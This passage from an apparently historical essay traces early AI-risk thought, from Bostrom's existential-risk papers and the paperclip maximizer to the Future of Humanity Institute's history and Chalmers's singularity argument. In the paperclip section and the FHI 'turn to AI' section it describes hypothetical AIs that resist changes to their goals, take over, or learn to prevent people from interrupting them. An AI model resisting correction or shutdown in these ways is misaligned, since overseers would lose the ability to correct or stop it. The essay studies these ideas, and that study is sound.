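If people can't rely on locks, much more depends on getting the top goal right. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed one that did not require programmers to write down the whole of morality. He noted that people often ask for things they don't want. For example, a man who wants a diamond might ask for box A when the diamond is in box B. A helpful machine that knew this would give him box B. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to do something similar for all of humanity. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and it would act where those predicted wishes agreed.

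The proposal would spare programmers from choosing everyone's values, but they would still have to decide what counts as an improved version of a person. That is itself a moral decision, and different choices could lead to different wishes. Improved people might also agree on very little. Yudkowsky described an aim but had no method for predicting what improved people would want.

### Bostrom between the list and the university

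Bostrom wrote his September 1996 posts using an address at the London School of Economics, where he was a doctoral student whose thesis was about probability. He also brought the list's subjects into his professional work. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), he argued that philosophers could make themselves useful by thinking about the long-range future.

Bostrom's paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) argued that superhuman AI could well arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. He estimated that matching the human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The lower figure came from Moravec, who had scaled up from the retina, and the higher one from multiplying the number of connections in the brain by how often they carry signals. The thousandfold difference amounts to only ten doublings of computer power, so Bostrom expected hardware to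 reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. The fastest supercomputers did reach the higher figure in time, but nobody had the software to match. Unlike many posts on the list, the paper gave numbers that others could check, but it was mostly about timing rather than the dangers he had described in 1996.

Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998 to bring together transhumanists of all political views. Bostrom writes in his history that they also wanted a "more mature and academically respectable" transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in earlier groups. They started an online scholarly journal, and Bostrom produced the association's *Transhumanist FAQ* after more than fifty people commented on drafts. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members.

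Bostrom's own essays from this period also present the movement to outsiders. *What Is Transhumanism?* (Bostrom 1998) described its ideas as a new paradigm taking shape among leading scientists, and gave little sign that many of the discussions took place on email lists. More had made optimism a principle of the movement, but in *Transhumanist Values* Bostrom rejected the assumption that transhumanists must be optimists about technology. He thought one could want to transform humanity and still believe that the attempt might destroy it, and he named the extinction of intelligent life as an extreme possibility.

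### Who said it first?

*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reports that the original list's public archive contains about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors, but begins only in 1996. Members had reportedly agreed to keep the earlier posts private. There is also a gap of about a year and a half between this archive and the archive of the list's successor. All 17 issues of *Extropy* survive as scans, but according to *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, some cannot be searched by text. It is therefore very hard to prove that nobody on the list had expressed an idea before a given date.

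The posts of September 1996 also refer to older discussions. Bostrom began by answering something Hanson had said, and the next day he described runaway self-improvement as Clemmensen's view. Members therefore had these ideas by then at the latest, and may have had them for years. Some of the ideas came from published work by Good and Vinge.

Even names and dates need checking. The archived copy of Bostrom's first post is missing the sender's address and part of the text, but he signed it, and replies by Hanson and Clemmensen quote his university address. *Extropians By Subject*, an index of messages for August 2000, lists a message dated February 2036. The dates in the 1996 thread are more trustworthy because the posts quote one another in a consistent order.

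It can also be unclear how seriously people meant what they wrote. In another discussion of how superintelligences would behave, a member, almost certainly Clemmensen, admitted in a reply to Bostrom that he did not really believe his own description of how they would act. Clemmensen's post about computing capacity is good evidence that the argument was circulating by 1996, but weaker evidence that he believed it.

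The archive is much better evidence of who knew whose ideas. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes *Superintelligence* as a response to ideas that Bostrom met when he became a transhumanist, and the thread supports this. Clemmensen replied to Bostrom with a warning that a machine could destroy humanity as a side effect, and Bostrom discussed Clemmensen's views the next morning. But Bostrom had started the exchange with his own argument about manipulation, and the surviving posts do not show whether he had already thought of the side-effect danger himself.

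## Bostrom defines existential risk, 2001 to 2005

Members of the transhumanist lists discussed many disasters but had no name for what those disasters had in common. In April 2001 Bostrom, then a philosophy lecturer at Yale, spoke about the subject at a gathering of Drexler's Foresight Institute in Palo Alto. He announced a longer draft on the institute's website, in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, and asked for comments. The final version, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), contains the definition that Ord and others later adapted.

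Bostrom first sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk can be personal, local or global, and either endurable or terminal. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal. A risk can be terminal without being fatal. Life imprisonment, for example, is terminal for one person because it destroys the chance of living the life that person hoped for.

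His definition applies this idea to everyone at once. An existential risk is one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". "Earth-originating intelligent life" is broader than "humanity". Moravec could have accepted this definition, because under it the loss of biological humans would not automatically be an existential disaster if our machines replaced us and flourished.

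Bostrom also made risk depend on what people know at the time. Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counted the first test as an existential risk because there was some doubt when it took place.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". Three of the classes are defined in terms of posthumanity, by which he meant a society of beings with much greater mental and physical abilities than ours and much longer lives.

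A bang is a sudden disaster that ends intelligent life. For example, a terrorist might release microscopic robots that copy themselves until they have eaten the biosphere. In a crunch, people survive but can never become posthuman, perhaps because a religious or ecological movement takes over the world, halts technological progress and uses surveillance to prevent revolt. In a shriek, a posthuman society arises but achieves only a small part of what was possible and desirable. For instance, someone who had uploaded his mind to a computer might make himself far more intelligent than everyone else, stop others from uploading and arrange the world to suit himself. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually loses whatever made it valuable.

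Bostrom listed eleven kinds of bang, roughly from most to least probable, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth. He ranked it below nanotechnological attack, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, but above an engineered virus or an asteroid. He offered this order only as a basis for discussion. His example of a badly programmed superintelligence closely resembles Yudkowsky's Riemann hypothesis machine, and he cited Yudkowsky for further analysis.

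Superintelligence also appears in the other classes. A machine with faulty goals, or one that faithfully served a small group of owners, might take over without killing everyone, which would be a shriek. In a footnote to the crunches, Bostrom considered a machine that holds humanity back forever. (He wrote "whimper" there, apparently by mistake.) He thought humanity was extremely unlikely to die in a conventional war with robots of about human intelligence, a story he regarded as common in the mass media.

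Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He called this a subjective opinion, and he did not give a date or show how he had combined the separate risks. The figure covers more than extinction, because a failure ever to reach posthumanity would also count as an existential disaster.

### Lost potential and lost lives

Parfit had explained why extinction would be so much worse than a war with survivors. Bostrom's definition extends this concern to futures in which nobody dies early. If technology stalled permanently at about its present level and people lived contentedly for another million years, Bostrom would count that as an existential disaster. He would not count a world war that killed two billion people as one if the survivors rebuilt within a century.

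The number of deaths matters little to Bostrom's classification. He called the world wars, the Black Death and AIDS tragic, but wrote that from the perspective of humanity as a whole they were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", and that they had not changed the long-term fate of the species.

However, counting stagnation as a disaster requires saying what humanity has the potential for. Bostrom's definition leaves this open, but his four classes define it in terms of posthumanity. Someone who thinks a long and comfortable human future would be good enough can accept the definition and still deny that stagnation is a catastrophe. Others may think posthumans would lose something important about being human, and so count some of Bostrom's successes as failures. Bostrom admitted that we cannot identify shrieks without knowing what is desirable, though he thought some scenarios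 would qualify on most reasonable views. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012), he offered what he called an improved classification.

He also noticed, but did not try to resolve, an awkward question about who gets to enjoy the posthuman future. If a good future must include most of the people alive today, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead.

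### Maxipok

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb for people who want to act for the good of humanity as a whole. He named it maxipok, from "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", and counted any outcome that avoids existential disaster as okay.

Maxipok does not distinguish between better and worse okay outcomes. Suppose that a cautious policy gives an 81 per cent chance of an okay outcome and a bold one gives 80 per cent. Under maxipok, the cautious policy is better. But if an okay outcome were worth 100 under the cautious policy and 102 under the bold one, the bold policy would have the higher expected value, at 81.6 compared with 81. Bostrom did not claim that the rule was always valid, and he accepted that there are moral aims besides preventing disaster.

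Bostrom distinguished maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. He argued that the worst case is always extinction, because some physical catastrophe might already be heading towards us from a distant galaxy. Under maximin, we should therefore act as if extinction were imminent and start partying.

Bostrom's practical advice included "differential technological development", which means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that vaccines, for example, come before biological weapons. He also argued that a country or coalition should be prepared to use force against a state that refused to regulate extremely dangerous nanotechnology, if persuasion had failed and inaction would probably lead to an existential catastrophe. The definition of existential risk then has serious political consequences, because governments would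 be using force based on a prediction about a weapon that nobody had used.

### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom tried to calculate how many lives are lost for each century that a civilization delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own.

Bostrom assumed that the supercluster has about ten trillion (10¹³) stars. If ten billion biological people could live around each one, there would be 10²³ people at any time. If each person lived about a century, each century of delay would mean 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion fewer for every second.

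The number is much larger if people can live as computer simulations. Bostrom used an estimate from an unpublished manuscript that a hypothetical computer drawing on the resources of one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and he put the human brain at 10¹⁷. That gives 10²⁵ simulated people per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster, so a century of delay would lose 10³⁸ lives. He converted this to about 10²⁹ lives per second, though dividing by the number of seconds in a century gives about 3 × 10²⁸.

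Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of disaster should come before speed, even though this argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. A disaster that prevents colonization would lose far more lives than a delay. Let N be the number of lives per year in the settled supercluster, and let T be the number of years that it stays settled. A delay of d years loses N × d lives. Cutting the risk of disaster by one percentage point saves 0.01 × N × T lives on average. The two are equal when d = 0.01 × T. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even if T is only one billion, cutting the risk by one percentage point saves as many lives on average as a delay of 10 million years would lose.

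N cancels out of this comparison, so safety would matter more than speed even if ten billion people stayed on Earth, as long as their descendants could survive for a billion years. The enormous populations matter when comparing existential risk reduction with ordinary good causes such as relieving poverty. Bostrom thought that standard utilitarians should make existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

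The comparison is very sensitive to T. If civilization faced a one-in-a-thousand chance of destruction every year, it would last a thousand years on average, and cutting risk by a percentage point would justify only ten years of delay. The philosopher David Thorstad later raised objections of this kind. Discounting also shrinks the result. If each year's welfare counts for 1 per cent less than the previous year's, the percentage point justifies roughly a year or two of delay. Bostrom wrote that the loss from delay would still be huge with some discounting, which is true, but his figure of 10 million years would no longer hold.

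According to the EA Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, writers now usually use the phrase to mean the loss from failed rather than delayed expansion. The confusion is understandable, since Bostrom's conclusion was about failure even though his subtitle was about delay.

### Rejecting the utilitarian premises

Bostrom gave a separate figure that counts only biological humans, for readers who doubt that simulated people would have experiences or that their lives would be worth as much as ours. That figure is a million billion times smaller, but it is still enormous, and using it doesn't change the comparison between safety and speed.

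Rejecting total utilitarianism is more damaging to Bostrom's argument. Like Sidgwick's view, total utilitarianism treats a failure to create happy people as a loss. Bostrom claimed that other views could support a similar conclusion if they add up benefits and weigh them equally regardless of how many people there are or when they live. Such views could value friendship or noble character as well as pleasure.

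He also discussed a "person-affecting" version of utilitarianism, on which our duties are mainly to people who exist now or who will come to exist. On this view, extinction is bad only because it makes actual lives worse. He estimated that it would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years in total. He put this loss in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

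He then gave these utilitarians a reason to care about colonization after all. New medicine might let some people now alive survive long enough to enjoy it, perhaps for billions of years, and he thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 per cent. The expected benefit to them could then be astronomical. This argument is weaker than the one for total utilitarians because it depends on a small chance of an almost unlimited reward, and many people distrust such gambles.

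Even if it works, it favours speed much more than the original argument does. In the 2002 paper Bostrom put deaths at 150,000 a day, which over ten years comes to about 550 million people, or 9 per cent of a world population of six billion. If waiting ten years would reduce existential risk by one percentage point, a total utilitarian should wait, but someone who cares only about giving living people a chance at the posthuman future should not, because 9 per cent of them would die in the meantime. Bostrom accepted that such a person would have to balance the risk of a catastrophe against that of people dying of old age. He added that views which mix utilitarian and other principles might support either conclusion.

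### The paperclip machine

In a short conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) considered what goals a superintelligence might have. He saw no reason for its motives to resemble ours. Its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. If well-meaning programmers made a serious mistake, the machine might turn "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities".

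Bostrom argued that even a very clever machine would not give up a stupid goal, because it would judge any change to its goal by the goal it already had. A new goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so the machine would refuse to change. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that started out friendly to humans would not deliberately become unfriendly. He limited the argument to machines with a clearly defined top goal, since people often don't have one, and he thought the argument was a good reason to build machines that way. But such a design would also preserve any mistake the programmers had made. Bostrom later generalized the point about arbitrary goals as the orthogonality thesis.

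He also suggested that instead of spelling out everything we want, we could ask the superintelligence how we would judge an outcome if we had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think. Yudkowsky developed a similar idea the following year in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.

People disagree about who first used the paperclip example. An older version of the *Paperclip maximizer* wiki entry on LessWrong, the community site Yudkowsky founded, credited Bostrom's 2003 paper. Editors of the Alignment Forum's *paperclip maximizer* entry replaced a reference to conversations between the two men with a claim that Yudkowsky mentioned it first on the Extropians' list, according to the entry's revision history. The current version of LessWrong's entry, *Squiggle Maximizer*, also credits Yudkowsky.

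Yudkowsky mentioned a machine devoted to making endless paperclips in a post to the list on 11 March 2003. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Germany that began in late July. But he must have written it earlier, possibly before March, so the dates don't show who used the example first. He cites Yudkowsky on friendliness and on the AI-box experiment but credits nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky believes that he used the example in an even earlier post, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but nobody seems to have done so.

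The two men also seem to have drawn different lessons from it. In Bostrom's version, the programmers give the machine the wrong goal. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky said he had in mind a machine that ends up with an arbitrary goal even though its makers tried to give it a different one. Choosing a better goal would solve Bostrom's problem but not Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky gave this explanation years later, so it is weak evidence of what he meant in 2003.

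The dispute over who thought of the paperclips is less important than it looks, because Clemmensen had already described in 1996 a machine that destroys humanity as a side effect of pursuing its goal. The paperclips were a good example of this idea, and the example spread partly because paperclips are so harmless.

In this paper, Bostrom advised building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" to minimize the overall risk, because it could protect us from other dangers, especially nanotechnology. Suppose that nanotechnology and superintelligence each carry a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and that a safe superintelligence would remove the risk from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 10 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, we have to survive both, and the total risk is 19 per cent. But this assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous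 whenever it arrives. If hurrying raised its risk to 30 per cent, it would be safer to wait.

### One power at the top

In the same 1996 thread, Hanson expected many AIs to police one another, while Bostrom feared that one would get far ahead. Bostrom later introduced the term "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and can control important matters such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic, an unchallengeable superintelligence, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent colonies in space.

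Bostrom had first used the term "singleton" in an appendix to the 2002 paper, to explain how humanity might avoid a whimper. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they could evolve quickly. Suppose some of them spend everything on making copies and grow in number by 10 per cent a year, while others spend a little on music and grow by 9 per cent. If the two groups start out the same size, after 500 years the copiers outnumber the music lovers by nearly 100 to 1. A society could tax the copiers to protect the music lovers, but societies that didn't would eventually outgrow it. Bostrom thought a singleton might be the only way to prevent this.

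A singleton could also stop arms races and a wasteful scramble to colonize space. But if it turned bad, it would itself be an existential disaster, because people would have nowhere to escape to and no better society to imitate, and surveillance might keep it in power forever.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. One of his reasons was the historical trend from small bands to chiefdoms, nation states and international institutions. But every earlier step left rivals in existence, so the trend is weak evidence that a singleton will form.

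### What was new

Most of the disasters in the 2002 paper were already familiar. Leslie had surveyed many of them in a book that Bostrom called excellent, and Drexler had written about dangerous nanotechnology. Bostrom complained that scholars had done more work on the dung fly than on existential risks. He was exaggerating, but he still counted only three serious books and one major paper on the subject in recent years (Bostrom, 2009).

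Bostrom put extinction and permanent failure in one category and gave two reasons to treat them differently from other risks. People usually learn to manage dangers by trial and error, but nobody can learn from an existential disaster. Preventing one also benefits every country and all future generations, so any single country or company has too little incentive to pay for it.

Bostrom did not cite all the work he drew on. He doesn't cite Parfit in either the 2002 paper or *Astronomical Waste*, although Parfit's comparison of the two wars is the clearest precedent for both. In 2003 he wrote that superintelligence might be the last invention humans ever need to make, without mentioning Good. He had very probably seen Good's remark, because he cites the paper by Vinge that quotes it. He does cite a precedent for his calculation of lives lost through delay, Milan Ćirković's 2002 estimate that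 at least 10⁴⁶ lives are lost with each century of delay. Bostrom replaced this with a more cautious figure and added the comparison with existential risk, which reversed the practical lesson.

The 2002 paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Oxford's online archive lists the paper as peer reviewed, but the journal's readers were much more likely than most philosophers to agree that becoming posthuman would be a success. *Astronomical Waste* appeared in *Utilitas*, an academic journal devoted to utilitarianism, and Bostrom thanked the moral philosophers John Broome and Roger Crisp for their comments. The paper barely mentions machines, except to suggest that a technological singularity might let people then alive enjoy the colonized universe. By 2003, Bostrom had published his argument about the value of the future in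 a philosophy journal, but his argument about the goals of machines only in a volume of conference papers.

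## The Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2024

In 2005, James Martin, a technology entrepreneur who wrote about the future, gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million, its largest gift until then. Bostrom was then a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. He heard about Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's fundraisers. Staff later said that Bostrom had won Martin over at a dinner, but according to Ough, Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when.

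A small part of the gift paid for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group within the Faculty, for three years. The institute announced on its first website that it wanted to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". It could afford three researchers besides Bostrom. Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom knew from the Extropians, started in January 2006 and rented a room in Derek Parfit's house, where Bostrom also lodged. Toby Ord was another early recruit.

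Much of what outsiders know about the institute comes from its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Sandberg worked there for almost all of its existence, and he warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. Ough interviewed former staff and some critics, but the chair of the Faculty declined to comment, so the Faculty's perspective is mostly missing.

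### Enhancement, catastrophe and a blog

The institute's first large project, from 2006 to 2008, was a study of human enhancement for the European Union. The Oxford researchers worked on ways of improving memory and thinking. In 2006 Bostrom and Ord also published the "reversal test" in the journal *Ethics*. Under this test, someone who thinks it would be bad if people became more intelligent must consider whether it would be good if they became less intelligent. If that would be bad too, the objector has to explain why the present level is the best one. Otherwise the objection may just be a preference for the familiar.

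Funding partly determined what the staff studied. Sandberg recalls that they delivered what the EU had paid for while keeping some time for the questions they really cared about. They also needed papers that other academics would recognize, and by July 2007 they had produced 40 journal papers, about two a month. Sandberg quotes an online comment which complained that the institute had to do less relevant work to win academic grants, and that private donors might then hold this work against it.

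Still, enhancement already interested the two transhumanists. Funding more clearly influenced the choice of subject for the institute's later study of how insurers use catastrophe models. The reinsurance company Amlin contributed £0.9 million, and Sandberg admits that the subject was "not a natural fit". The institute wound down most of its enhancement work around 2010, because the philosophical debate had settled into fixed positions and other subjects seemed more urgent.

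In 2008 the institute held a conference on one of these subjects, global catastrophic risks, and Yudkowsky spoke at it. That year Oxford University Press also published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The book covered asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology, among other dangers, and Yudkowsky wrote the chapter on AI. He distinguished between makers who want the wrong thing and makers whose machine doesn't do what they expected. Bostrom's reading of the paperclip example differs from Yudkowsky's in the same way.

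*Global Catastrophic Risks* put Yudkowsky's ideas into a book from a leading university press six years before the same press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom, an editor of the earlier book who held a post at Oxford, gave Yudkowsky's ideas legitimacy by printing an essay by Yudkowsky, who had no degree, beside chapters by established scientists. Ough places the symbolic entry of these ideas into academia later, with a chapter that Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote together.

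The institute also helped start *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about how to reason better, in November 2006. Yudkowsky wrote for it, as did Robin Hanson, by then an economics professor and a research associate of the institute. The two had argued about self-improving machines on the Extropians' list ten years earlier, and they resumed the argument on the blog. The blog later became Hanson's personal site, and LessWrong grew out of it as a separate forum.

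### The turn to AI

Members of the institute had talked about dangerous AI for years, but it wasn't central to their research. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). A study group at the institute discussed his drafts and wrote papers on related problems.

In January 2011 the institute held its first conference devoted to AI. Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave a talk, and the organizers circulated an early manuscript of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* three years before its publication. A second conference followed in December 2012, alongside an existing scientific meeting on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, was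 the main speaker at another Oxford conference in 2013.

The institute also hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to do technical research on AI safety. According to Sandberg, the staff began to publish at AI conferences partly because many AI researchers doubted that the subject had any real science in it. For example, in 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau wrote about machines that learn from rewards. If such a machine receives less reward whenever someone interrupts it, it may learn to prevent interruptions. They looked for ways to adjust the learning process so that it wouldn't. Turing and Good had both worried about switching machines off, but Armstrong and Orseau made this a mathematical problem about a particular kind of system.

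Eric Drexler, who joined the institute in 2011, thought about AI differently from Bostrom. In a 2019 report, he argued that many specialized services could provide most of the benefits of superintelligence, often with little need for a single machine pursuing its own goals.

### From neglected topic to separate organization

Sandberg compares the institute to a greenhouse. Its staff would look for an important, neglected topic and do enough work on it to show that progress was possible. They would then set out a research programme, attract able people to it, and let the topic go once it could survive elsewhere.

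The clearest example is AI governance, the study of how laws, companies and governments should manage the technology. Even if engineers knew how to build a safe system, they might not take the time to do it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, first released in 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a mathematical model to show that competitors in a winner-takes-all race can have reason to choose speed over safety.

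In a simplified example, two evenly matched companies each value winning at 100, losing safely at 0 and a disaster at minus 100. Testing a system cuts the risk of disaster from 20 to 5 per cent, but a company that skips the tests will always beat one that doesn't. If both companies test, each can expect 42.5. If only one skips the tests, it can expect 60 and its rival minus 20. If both skip them, each can expect 20. Each company therefore does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they both tested.

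In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined the institute to lead a group on AI governance. A workshop that year on malicious uses of AI brought in outside researchers, who helped write an influential report. Dafoe published a research agenda in 2018, and his group became the largest team at the institute. In 2021 the group left Oxford and became an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

The topic had matured, but Sandberg says that the group left to escape restrictions imposed by the Faculty's administrators, so it might have stayed longer without them. Ough thinks AI governance would have developed without the institute, but more slowly and with fewer trained people. Nobody can test this, but it seems reasonable, because governments were likely to take an interest in the technology eventually.

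The institute also spread its ideas through people who left. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough credits Jan Leike, a former researcher there, with helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, and in his later book he adds Paul Christiano. In this method, people compare a system's answers, a second program learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the system is rewarded for answers the program rates highly. Companies now use it to train the language models behind chatbots. Both men did this work after leaving the institute, so it is better evidence of the kind of people the institute attracted than of what they learned there.

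The institute had so many former staff partly because Bostrom preferred short contracts. Sandberg guesses that about 30 per cent of the people it hired were offered an extension when their first contract ended. Many alumni went to AI companies, think tanks and government agencies.

### What the institute claimed as its own

In the final report, Sandberg remarks on how many basic concepts "originally invented at FHI" have become almost commonplace. He names twelve as foundational:

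- existential risks
- singletons
- astronomical waste
- information hazards
- the unilateralist's curse
- differential technological development
- crucial considerations
- exploratory engineering
- whole brain emulation
- macrostrategy
- grand futures
- structured transparency

At least four of these (existential risks, singletons, astronomical waste and differential technological development) come from Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2003, which the Future of Humanity Institute labels "pre-FHI" on its closing website. Whole brain emulation is a version of what the Extropians called uploading. The institute formulated this existing idea through a workshop in 2007 and a report the next year on the technology needed to copy a brain into software.

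The institute deserves more credit for the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas described in a 2016 paper. For example, ten laboratories might each discover how to make a dangerous virus, when publishing the method would do more harm than good. If each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish, and they make their mistakes independently, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. The risk grows with the number of laboratories, even if all of them mean well. The method is also an "information hazard", Bostrom's term for true information that can cause harm.

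Sandberg admits elsewhere in the report that the institute was often not the only early actor, and that outsiders did most of the work in building some of these fields. The subtitle of Ough's article is less careful, crediting the institute with bringing us the concept of existential risk. The institute did give researchers on the subject salaries, colleagues and an Oxford affiliation, which probably helped the concept more than another definition would have.

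### The freeze

The institute was short of money for years. Up to 2016, the Martin School, Amlin and private donors gave it a little over £4 million. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it a £13.3 million grant, the largest in the Faculty's history at the time. The institute grew to about 40 staff, but much of the grant was never spent. Sandberg blames the Faculty's limited capacity to process new hires and its 2020 freeze on hiring and fundraising.

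The institute attributed its slow demise to bureaucracy. One administrator counted 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. During the pandemic, a donor offered to fund an expansion of the institute's COVID-19 forecasts, but the expansion never happened because accepting the money through the university proved too difficult. Former staff told Ough that they thought the freeze was meant to stifle their work.

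Some former staff put part of the blame on the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been a senior member of staff, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff annoyed the university by using Gmail instead of the official email system and by travelling without risk assessments. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran a programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meant, but said it reached the Faculty and set the institute back by about a year. Sandberg conceded the institute did not invest enough in university politics.

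Carla Cremer, once a research scholar at the institute, told Ough that a good part of its research was of low quality. She thought researchers should study the institutions and incentives that produce all existential risks, rather than sort the risks into separate categories such as AI and pandemics. Ough reports the usual reply, that such work is worth doing but unlikely to give a small institute quick results.

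Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of the institute, said the Faculty cared about papers in prestigious journals, while the institute cared about ideas that could improve the world. An academic from another department had the impression that Oxford's philosophers "didn't have much regard" for the institute. If so, the academic standing that Bostrom's ideas gained from Oxford came more from the university's name than from his colleagues' approval.

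### The email and the closure

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to the Extropians in 1996. In a discussion about offensive ways of speaking, he had written "Blacks are more stupid than whites", and said that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He added that he did not dislike black people, and used a racial slur to describe how most readers would understand him. By his own account, he had apologized within a day. He published the email himself because he had learned that Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist who had become a critic of the movement, was about to publish it.

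Bostrom now wrote that he completely repudiated the "disgusting email". He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, food and health care leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive ability. But he said it was outside his expertise whether genes also contribute to differences between groups. He also denied supporting eugenics "as the term is commonly understood". The Guardian article *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, reports that some academics found such answers evasive and that the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words. Torres and others took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism.

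Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. Late that year the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Oxford has said very little about why it closed the institute. In its public statement, the university said that it regularly considers the best structures for research, and it recognized the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field". It sent Ough the same statement in reply to his detailed questions. Oxford has not contradicted Bostrom, who says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had nothing to do with the decision.

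The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot have started the conflict, though it may have made the institute harder to save. The Faculty probably did not object to the subject alone, since it still housed the Global Priorities Institute when the Future of Humanity Institute closed. MacAskill and others there also studied the long-term future, but in a style closer to conventional academic philosophy.

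## Chalmers analyses the intelligence explosion, 2009 to 2012

Chalmers, who was not part of Bostrom's institute, took up the intelligence explosion while the institute was still working mostly on enhancement and catastrophes. He had been interested in the idea since he was a graduate student in the early 1990s. It felt like his own then, but he later thought he had probably picked it up from others, such as Moravec. He first saw the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. In 2009 he accepted an invitation to speak at the Singularity Summit in New York, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. He expanded the talk into *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a paper of almost sixty pages in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

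Chalmers wrote that his themes had been "discussed many times before by others, especially in the nonacademic circles" of internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops. He wanted to examine the reasoning more rigorously and to "help bring these themes to the attention of philosophers and scientists". He suspected that the subject's speculative flavour had put academics off. According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), some critics dismissed claims about the singularity as pseudo-scientific, although a European conference on computing and philosophy gave the subject its own track in 2009.

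### The argument

Chalmers used three terms for levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters (the equivalence premise).
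2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision not to build the machines might do this. Chalmers did not count a simple inability to build better machines as a defeater, because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if the term covered anything that prevents superintelligence.

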